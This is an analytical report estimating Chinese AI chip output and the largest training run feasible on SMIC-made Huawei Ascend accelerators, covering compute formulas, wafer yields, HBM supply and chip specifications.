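# The largest AI training run possible on Chinese-made accelerators

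## How the size of a training run is measured, and which chips count as Chinese-made

Training a large language model takes so much arithmetic that developers wire together thousands of accelerators, processors built for AI work, and run them for weeks. The American company Nvidia makes the most powerful accelerators, and the United States restricts their sale to China. China's main alternative is the Ascend line, which Huawei designs and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest chip foundry, increasingly fabricates. A set of chips has a ceiling, the largest training run it could complete in a given time. The ceiling for SMIC-made Ascends matters to arguments over export controls because it limits what Chinese developers could train without foreign processors. An analyst who mixes units or counts chips that SMIC did not make can get the ceiling badly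 wrong.

### What happens in a training run

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the numbers that determine how it predicts the next token from the ones before it. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model makes these predictions across trillions of tokens and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the error. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a grader scores them and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, describes post-training as less compute-intensive than pre-training, but estimates that the final pre-training run may take a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a new model. Experiments, smaller trial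 models and post-training use the rest.

Training compute, the size of a training run, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures hardware speed. Unless stated otherwise, training compute covers only the final pre-training run.

Older language models used every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called its active parameters. LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active per token on average.

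### Two formulas for training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it read can estimate its training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, hence Epoch AI's rule of two operations per connection. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI.) The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about four more. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) credits the approximation to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and cautions that the true figure varies with the implementation.

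For LongCat-2.0, which was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, Cunningham obtains about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.4 × 10^26, about 33 times as much, so the total size of a mixture-of-experts model is a poor guide to the compute used to train it. The formula also omits some computation, including the attention mechanism that relates tokens to one another and the routing between experts, and Cunningham treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Reinforcement learning needs a separate count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two forward passes for each generated token in addition to the usual training step, for a total of roughly 10 operations per parameter instead of 6.

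The same quantity follows from the hardware:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s × MFU × uptime share × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the speed listed on a chip's data sheet. Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, is the share of that peak used for the model's own arithmetic while training is running. Chips fall short of the peak because they wait for data from memory or other chips. The uptime share is the fraction of calendar time when the run makes lasting progress. A chip failure may stop the run. Engineers then restart it from the last saved copy of the model, and the run loses whatever the cluster computed since that copy.

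Older versions of the formula, such as the one in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), combine both losses into a single utilization rate and suggest 30% as a baseline. Separate rates are more informative because better software may raise MFU, while more reliable hardware may raise uptime. Cunningham assumes an MFU of 30% and an uptime share of 40% to 75% for Ascend-class clusters, which leaves 12% to 22.5% of peak performance. However, his uptime share also accounts for communication delays, which lower MFU too. Combining MFU and uptime figures from different sources can therefore easily subtract the same loss twice.

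A small example uses the formulas together. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study of how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, pairs a model of 1 billion parameters with 20 billion tokens, so C is 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. If a developer trained this model on eight H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, each chip would have a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At an MFU of 30% and an uptime share of 75%, the eight chips together would average 1.78 × 10^15 useful FLOP/s and finish the run in about 67,400 seconds, a little under 19 hours.

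For a finished model, the model-side formula usually gives the better estimate of training compute, because developers disclose parameter and token counts more often than cluster performance. The largest possible run has to be estimated from the hardware, because there is no model yet with parameters and tokens to count. Where analysts can apply both methods, they can check one estimate against the other, though the check is only as good as the disclosures. Cunningham estimates that the LongCat run took about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips, and finds this consistent with Meituan's own report. Meituan published neither the duration nor the utilization, so part of the agreement depends on his assumptions about them.

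### Why the number format matters

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. BF16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8. A chip that supports FP8 usually runs it at twice its BF16 speed. For example, Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in FP8, according to Epoch AI.

The model-side formula gives the same C whichever number format the developer chose, but 10^25 FLOP in FP8 can take half the chip time of 10^25 FLOP in BF16. Switching from BF16 to FP8 can therefore nearly double the largest run a cluster can complete in a given time. The switch also adds risk, because 8 bits leave less precision for small adjustments to the parameters. Cunningham lists low-precision errors among the faults that can interrupt a large run.

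Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, has no native FP8 support, but the Ascend 950 series of 2026 does. The 950's most quoted speed, 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, is for FP4, a 4-bit format, and its FP8 speed is half that. To add up unlike chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's, using 16-bit speeds for the 910C and FP8 speeds for the 950. This is reasonable as a measure of supply, but converting a total in H100-equivalents into a total in FLOP requires knowing which format the training run uses.

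### The 10^26 threshold

The figure 10^26 FLOP comes up often in discussions of large training runs. It comes from the 2023 US executive order on AI, which, as Cunningham recounts, made it the threshold for reporting a model to the government. It then became shorthand for "frontier" training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute is a practical measure for regulators because it is easy to calculate, a developer can know it before releasing or even building a model, and evading a limit by using less compute generally yields a less capable model.

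That last link holds for a fixed architecture and training method, but both change. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final training than the weaker GPT-4.5. Western commentators regard Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as a frontier-class model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only 104 billion, and Cunningham estimates that its pre-training took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. Moonshot has not disclosed its training data, so Cunningham uses LongCat's 35 trillion tokens; with those inputs, the formula alone gives 2.2 × 10^25. Even with twice as many tokens, K3 would be well below the threshold.

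The 10^26 FLOP threshold also becomes less exclusive over time. Epoch AI projected that the number of models above it would grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. The threshold is still useful as a fixed amount of computation for comparing clusters, as long as readers don't treat it as a measure of a model's ability.

### Huawei, SMIC and the Ascend line

An accelerator is a package containing one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and memory that supplies them with data. Training chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic and connect to it through a very wide interface. LPDDR is a slower, more plentiful kind of memory.

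Huawei designs the logic dies but has no foundry of its own that makes them at scale. Its access to foreign foundries is restricted because the United States put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019, as Kwang and Lee recount in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made the original Ascend 910. The 910B and 910C followed, and then the 950, which comes in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, with the same logic but faster memory in the 950DT. *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*, from Tom's Hardware, noted that Huawei did not name the 950's foundry when it announced the chip. Epoch AI expects the 950 to rely far more on SMIC than the 910C did. The design fits that view, because Huawei shrank the logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, and defects on an immature process waste less silicon when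 dies are smaller.

### Three meanings of "Chinese-made"

Some "Chinese" accelerators are Huawei designs with dies made by TSMC. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that, despite the sanctions, Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. It adds that the US government, the teardown firm TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* shows photographs of a 910B die, allegedly from SMIC, with fewer cores than the TSMC-made 910, but the lower core count is evidence of a design change and doesn't identify the foundry. Even if SMIC made that die, the two accounts are compatible, because Patel and colleagues attribute the "vast majority" of these chips to TSMC and accept that SMIC can make them. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk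 and Torres, 2026) also traces most Ascend shipments in 2025 to stockpiled TSMC wafers. A model number such as 910C therefore doesn't show who made the die, so a training run completed on 910-series chips is good evidence about Huawei's designs, networks and software but poor evidence about what SMIC can supply.

A chip counts as SMIC-made if SMIC made its logic die, regardless of where its memory came from, which was often South Korea. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Smuggling may replace part of it. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei has told customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. In one smuggling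 route, packaging firms attach HBM to a nearly worthless processor and ship the package to Hong Kong under the processor's export code, and workshops in mainland China then detach the memory. The report relies on smugglers, customers and other unnamed people, and it does not establish how much memory is smuggled. Patel and colleagues described much the same method in April 2025, so the existence of the trade is more credible than any estimate of its size.

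A chip is strictly domestic if Chinese factories make both its logic dies and its memory. Huawei does not disclose who makes its memory, so it is hard to say how many Ascends qualify. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume, and that only 20% to 30% of the HBM3E, a recent generation, made by CXMT, the country's largest maker of working memory, is usable. The 950PR is the most likely to qualify. Huawei describes its memory as in-house HBM, but Epoch AI infers that it is closer to LPDDR, which CXMT could supply, partly from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic for HBM. If so, the 950PR has the most secure memory supply but is less suited to training than the 950DT. It moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second, compared with the 950DT's 4, and Huawei intends it for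 running finished models.

Each class has its own limit. China has a finite stock of TSMC-made dies and cannot replenish it at home. The limit for SMIC-made chips depends on SMIC's output and on how much memory Huawei can buy, stockpile or smuggle. The limit for strictly domestic chips is lower because it excludes foreign memory. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's 2026 output using memory from all sources is just under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, but Chinese HBM alone would hold it to around 1% through 2028.

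### Imported tools behind every class

Even a strictly domestic chip depends on foreign machines. SMIC prints its dies with immersion lithography scanners from the Dutch company ASML, which project deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water. The Netherlands has kept ASML's more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, so SMIC exposes the most critical layers two, three or four times to print equally fine features, which takes more machine time and causes more defects. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* attributed every advanced chip made in China to the installed ASML fleet. One estimate puts that fleet at 343 immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* calls the total plausible but questions some of the detail behind it.

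Chinese chipmakers still depend on foreign suppliers for the scanners they already own. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, the scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban such servicing for SMIC, CXMT and others. China has begun building its own immersion scanners, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The first go to chipmakers for validation, not volume production, and Tom's Hardware reports that many of their critical components still come from Japan.

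## How many accelerators China can make

SMIC's scanners print logic dies onto wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. The foundry tests the dies and cuts the wafer apart, and a packaging plant then mounts two working dies beside their memory to make one Ascend 910C or 950. Huawei's annual output therefore depends on whether working dies, memory or packaging runs short first. In most published models, the assumed limit is memory. A calculation that starts from the wafer supports this assumption for chips that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it leaves fewer spare logic dies than some of the models suggest.

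### Working dies per wafer

A foundry's yield is the share of its dies that work. The simplest model assumes that defects land at random and that a single defect ruins a die:

Y = exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. SMIC publishes neither its yield nor its defect density. Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, a 70% yield on the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². That implies D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same density an Ascend 950 die of 400 mm² would yield about 35%, and a 910C die of 665 mm² about 18%.

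The number of dies that fit on a wafer of diameter d, after subtracting the incomplete ones at the edge, is roughly

π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

which comes to 143 for the 950's die. About 51 of those would work, enough for 25 chips, so a million chips would take 39,500 wafers. If packaging also ruined one chip in five, the loss Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, the total would rise to 49,400 wafers, or about 4,100 a month for a year.

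| Chip design | Die yield | Working dies per wafer | Chips per wafer before packaging losses | Wafers a month for a million chips a year, after packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 400 mm² dies (Ascend 950) | 35% | 51 | 25 | 4,100 |
| Two 665 mm² dies (Ascend 910C) | 18% | 14 | 7 | 14,600 |
| One 800 mm² die (hypothetical) | 12% | 8 | 8 | 12,900 |

The table shows how many wafers Huawei saves by using smaller dies. A 910C contains two-thirds more logic silicon than a 950 but uses about three and a half times as many wafers. The hypothetical 800 mm² die has the same total area as the 950's two dies but needs three times as many wafers, because one defect ruins all of it. With two small dies, a defect ruins only one, and the packaging plant can pair the good ones. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also describes combining smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese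 designers to reach reasonable yields and large volumes. This makes assembly harder, though, and a failed package wastes good dies and scarce memory.

Reported yields at SMIC run from 20% to 70%, but die size may account for much of the spread. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, a Chinese rival to Huawei. A die of about 620 mm² would have that yield at 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Sohail, in *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, repeats a tipster's claim of 60% to 70%. The claim is weak evidence, but a die the size of a phone chip would yield about that much at the same defect density.

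Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's yield on AI chips to reach 30% by the end of 2025, according to a snippet relayed in Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. If the bank meant the 665 mm² die, the defect density would be closer to 0.18 and the yield on a 950 die would be 48%. Making a million 950s a year would then take about 3,000 wafers a month, compared with 7,300 at a 20% yield. The true figure could fall outside this range, because the 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process and the formula ignores dies that Huawei can still sell with their faulty parts switched off.

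### SMIC's capacity and the eight-month wait

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis study, puts SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre-class and finer processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A million 950s would take about 7% of the 2026 capacity. The study also claims that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month", which cannot be right for the 910 series. Even with no defects, that many wafers would hold only 1.6 million dies of 665 mm². At an 18% yield, they would produce about 285,000 working dies a month, or 3.4 million a year, so the intended figure was probably millions per year.

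Other reports imply much less capacity. Chinese chipmakers want to raise 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030, according to a Nikkei report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. A fivefold rise to 100,000 implies a national starting point of about 20,000, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC alone. At 20,000 wafers a month, a million 950s would take a fifth of capacity at a 35% yield and more than a third at 20%. An executive quoted in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* named "the quality and quantity of the output" as the main bottleneck.

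Huawei cannot get all of those wafers, and its own phone processors use the same lines. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider the shortage of wafers a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design. They wrote in July 2026, when Huawei already had the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM, and for such a product wafers may well run short first. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC's factories as a whole were close to full in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure includes older processes, so it is weak evidence of how full the 7-nanometre lines were.

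New factories should add some capacity. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, aims to make several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The Financial Times reported that three more plants are to make AI chips for Huawei, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. It is unclear who owns them. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and operates a network of factories, but Huawei told the Financial Times it had no plans for its own plants. If the three plants supply Ascend dies, SMIC will no longer make all of Huawei's domestic output.

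New capacity takes months to produce finished chips. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascends, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. A chip finished in December 2026 therefore began as a wafer no later than April, and lines that opened after April add nothing to that year's total. At 4,100 wafers a month, the eight-month cycle also keeps about 33,000 wafers in production at any moment, compared with 12,300 on a three-month cycle.

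### The stock of TSMC dies

Huawei avoided much of this delay in 2024 and 2025 because it already had dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC. They also estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. Those shipments contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have used 2.5 to 2.7 million, so the TSMC stock alone could have supplied every Ascend shipped in the two years.

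It is unclear how many of the dies in Huawei's 910-series chips came from SMIC and how many from TSMC. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei could package. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of them, because the 950 is slower on paper than the 910C. The 950's smaller dies are consistent with this, but Huawei could also have chosen them to get more chips from each wafer, even if SMIC was able to make the larger ones. SemiAnalysis expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, so the number of SMIC-made chips should be much clearer for the 950 generation.

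### Why HBM runs short before logic

A 910C needs eight HBM stacks of 16 GB each, so the stockpile of 13 million foreign stacks was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, according to Patel and colleagues, including 7 million in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. China had no domestic source of similar size. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. It estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs if it had unlimited HBM.

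The 5 million figure overstates the spare logic capacity unless yields are good. At the yields in the table above, making 5 million 910Cs a year would take 73,000 wafers a month, more than SemiAnalysis's own forecast of SMIC's entire advanced capacity for 2026. But HBM is still the tighter limit if SMIC allocates far fewer wafers to the 910C. Ten thousand wafers a month, a sixth of that capacity, would supply nearly 700,000 910Cs a year, more than twice as many as CXMT's memory could equip.

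The behaviour of buyers and governments supports the same conclusion. Patel and colleagues note that in trade talks with Washington, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM but not for access to TSMC or lithography machines. Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers had raised prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs complicated their expansion, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Standard.

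CXMT's difficulty is stacking. A manufacturer thins several memory dies, drills thousands of vertical connections through them and bonds them together. *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reports that CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 has a yield of 25% to 30%, with problems in the vertical connections and the alignment of layers. Later quality checks reject more stacks, bringing the total failure rate to about 80%. If a stack works only when all eight layers are sound, a 27% yield corresponds to an 85% success rate per layer. At that rate, a twelve-layer stack would yield only 14%. A bad layer also wastes the good layers bonded to it, whereas a manufacturer can discard a bad logic die before packaging.

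CXMT's yield for HBM3E is 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, according to The Standard. In testing, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, and mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Two of Huawei's competitors, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, are already testing the memory, so Huawei may not get all of it.

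Smuggling adds an unknown amount of HBM. Epoch AI estimates it from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly supply restricted memory to China. It counts revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled memory, converts it into memory at $15 per GB and assigns 80% to Huawei. For 2026 the result is enough HBM for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs. That is under 8 million GB, worth about $115 million at the assumed price. If smugglers charged three times as much, the same revenue would mean a third as much memory. Other smugglers would add to the total. SemiAnalysis believed in September 2025 that the trade through these two firms had stopped, and Epoch AI calls its own figure highly speculative.

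Huawei can also avoid the HBM shortage by using other memory. Epoch AI believes the 950PR uses LPDDR-like memory, which comes from production lines that CXMT already runs at scale. The shortage then becomes one of dies, because each additional 950PR still needs two from SMIC.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates chip production by counting the memory available through each channel, matching it to the chip that can use it and adding the results. Its median estimate for Huawei's 2026 production is 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100s by peak speed. The division by speed below follows from Epoch AI's conversion method, which counts a Huawei 950 as about half an H100.

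| Chip | Memory source | Units | H100-equivalents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR-like memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI calculates the 910C row from Huawei's memory inventory, assuming that the company received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 166 million GB. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million GB, allowing for packaging losses, which leaves enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI also assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips, which left enough stockpiled HBM for another 150,000. Most of the old stacks are HBM2E, an earlier generation that doesn't suit the 950DT, so Epoch AI assigns them all to the 910C.

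To estimate production of domestic 950DTs, Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC, a smaller manufacturer, makes a tenth as much as CXMT. Because the 30,000 figure is for the end of the year and chips are finished five months after work starts on their memory wafers, most of the new capacity comes too late to add to 2026 production. These two timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

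The estimate of 750,000 950PRs rests on weaker evidence. Epoch AI takes the number from a reported Huawei production target and checks only that CXMT could supply the memory. It notes that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this match offers limited support because half of the modelled total is a Huawei target. If Huawei missed that target by a third, output would fall to 1.25 million chips, or about 750,000 H100-equivalents.

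The SMIC-made share of the total depends mainly on the 910Cs, which could contain dies from either SMIC or the remaining TSMC stock. The three 950 rows add up to about 540,000 H100-equivalents, all with SMIC logic if Huawei has no other foundry for the 950. Using Epoch AI's median, SMIC-made output in 2026 is therefore between 540,000 and 880,000 H100-equivalents. Chips with HBM, which are better suited to training, account for about 500,000 of the 880,000.

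### Where other estimates differ

Estimates differ even for 2025. The US Commerce Department said in June of that year that China would make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both put Huawei's output at about 800,000. McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the firm's report gives 805,000 for 2025 and about 300,000 for 2026. Part of the remaining gap may come from differing definitions. If most Ascends that year used TSMC dies, the number of chips with Chinese-made logic could have been close to the Commerce Department's figure while total shipments were several times higher.

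For 2026, McGuire uses a median case of 1 million Huawei chips and a deliberately aggressive case of 2 million, each split equally between 910Cs and 950s. These equal about 650,000 and 1.3 million H100s by Epoch AI's conversion, compared with Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. McGuire's cases are assumptions drawn from public projections, whereas Epoch AI supports its total with a memory budget.

Bloomberg reported a smaller plan in 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, including the 910C. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would contain 3 million dies. Either Huawei raised its plans substantially as the 950PR took over, or one of the two figures is wrong.

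| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with CXMT's HBM alone | – |
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| IEEE ComSoc, on Huawei's plan | About 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all | – |
| Epoch AI, median | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

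The largest apparent conflict in the table, between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI for 2026, arises mostly because SemiAnalysis leaves out smuggled HBM and LPDDR. Their estimates for domestic HBM alone are close, at 250,000 to 300,000 chips from SemiAnalysis and 240,000 from Epoch AI, but SemiAnalysis assumes 910Cs with eight stacks each and Epoch AI assumes 950DTs with four. Epoch AI's chips would therefore contain just under a million stacks, half of what SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT. Some of the difference is memory that Epoch AI assigns to other chip designers.

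Huawei's announcements in September 2026 were more about launch dates than volumes. It moved the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year and scheduled the 960PR for the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. On JP Morgan's estimate of the production cycle, wafers for any 960DT finished by the end of March 2027 had to start by the end of July 2026. An earlier launch means better chips from a given supply of wafers and memory, but it does not increase that supply. Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

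### Domestic memory to 2030

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei can get HBM only from domestic factories and smugglers. Epoch AI's domestic case excludes smuggled HBM and the 950PR, which uses LPDDR. For 2026, it includes only the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Total domestic output would be closer to 500,000 if the 950PR's memory is Chinese, so the case is best read as a forecast of domestic chips with HBM.

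Output in this case grows to just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. The forecast assumes that CXMT increases its HBM production to 55,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, that yields improve, and that Huawei's share of the memory falls to 65% as other designers compete for it. If CXMT reached 100,000 wafers a month but only half the assumed yield, Huawei would get about half as much HBM from it. The yields of 20% to 30% reported in October 2026 make such a shortfall a real possibility, though they come from the very start of production, when yields are usually lowest.

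Smuggled HBM could in principle raise production more than any of these factors. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce about 11 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from domestic suppliers, but the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per GB. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Epoch AI offers only a rough scenario for 2030. It assumes that China's memory makers reach 2 million wafers a month, above an existing estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with eight times the 950's speed and 384 GB of memory. This would yield 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or roughly 3 to 4.5 million chips. Huawei has published no specifications for the 980, and more memory per chip would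 reduce the total.

By then SMIC could be the tighter limit. Its N+4 process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area than N+3. If speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, each 980 will need nearly seven times as much logic silicon as a 950. At the yields and packaging losses assumed earlier, making 3 to 4.5 million 980s would take about 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, at or above SMIC's entire forecast capacity for 2027. According to Global Times, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects the supply of AI memory to roughly match demand after mid-2028, while chips for computing may remain scarce.

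## What one Ascend chip contributes to training

The Ascend chips Huawei is making in 2026 differ more in memory than in arithmetic. A chip's contribution to a training run depends on its peak speed in the run's number format and on whether its memory can supply data fast enough to sustain that speed. The table gives speeds in trillions of FLOP/s and excludes the doubled figures that vendors quote for calculations in which half the numbers are zero.

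| Chip | Logic dies and process | Peak BF16 | Peak FP8 | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | One, 7 nm class | 320–400 | None | 64 | 1.6 | 2023 |
| Ascend 910C | Two, 7 nm class | 780 | None | 128 | 3.2 | Early 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | Two, SMIC N+3 | 425–486 | 804–919 | 112–128 | 1.4–1.6 | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | Two, SMIC N+3 | 425–547 | 804–1,034 | 96–144 | 4.0 | August 2026; in volume from the end of the year |
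| Ascend 960DT (announced) | Unpublished; probably SMIC N+3 | About 1,000, if half of FP8 | 2,000 | 288 | 9.6 | Early 2027 |
| Nvidia H100 | One, TSMC | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 2022 |
| Nvidia B300 | Two, TSMC | About 2,500 | About 5,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 2025 |

By these figures, a B300 is about five times as fast as a 950DT in BF16 or FP8. Epoch AI's ratio of nearly seven to one is for FP4, where the B300 is unusually strong, so it overstates the difference for a training run in either format.

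### Where the specifications conflict

In his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman Xu (2025) announced an FP8 speed of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s for both versions of the 950, and 144 GB of memory for the 950DT. The products on sale are slower. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* describes a cabinet of 64 950DT chips, each with 96 GB of memory, whose combined speed works out to 919 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The server in Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* has eight 950DTs and works out to 804 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

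According to a Huawei white paper summarised by Lockwood, the difference arises because Huawei sells the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 of its matrix cores switched on. Only the 36-core version exceeds the announced speed. The cabinet's figures match the 32-core version, and the server's match the 28-core version. Defective dies are a likely reason for switching cores off. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the 910B's lower core count was probably due to poor yields or scarce capacity at SMIC. The best 950DT figure for training estimates is 919 trillion, because it describes the system Huawei sells for training.

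Even that figure slightly overstates the chip's speed relative to the H100's. The white paper's peaks include the chip's vector units, which handle simpler operations, as well as the matrix cores that do most of the computation in training, while the H100's peak counts only matrix units. The Ascend's matrix cores run FP8 at twice their BF16 speed, so the difference between the chip's FP8 peak of 919 trillion operations per second and its BF16 peak of 486 trillion equals the matrix cores' BF16 speed, 433 trillion. Their FP8 speed is therefore 866 trillion, or 44% of the H100's.

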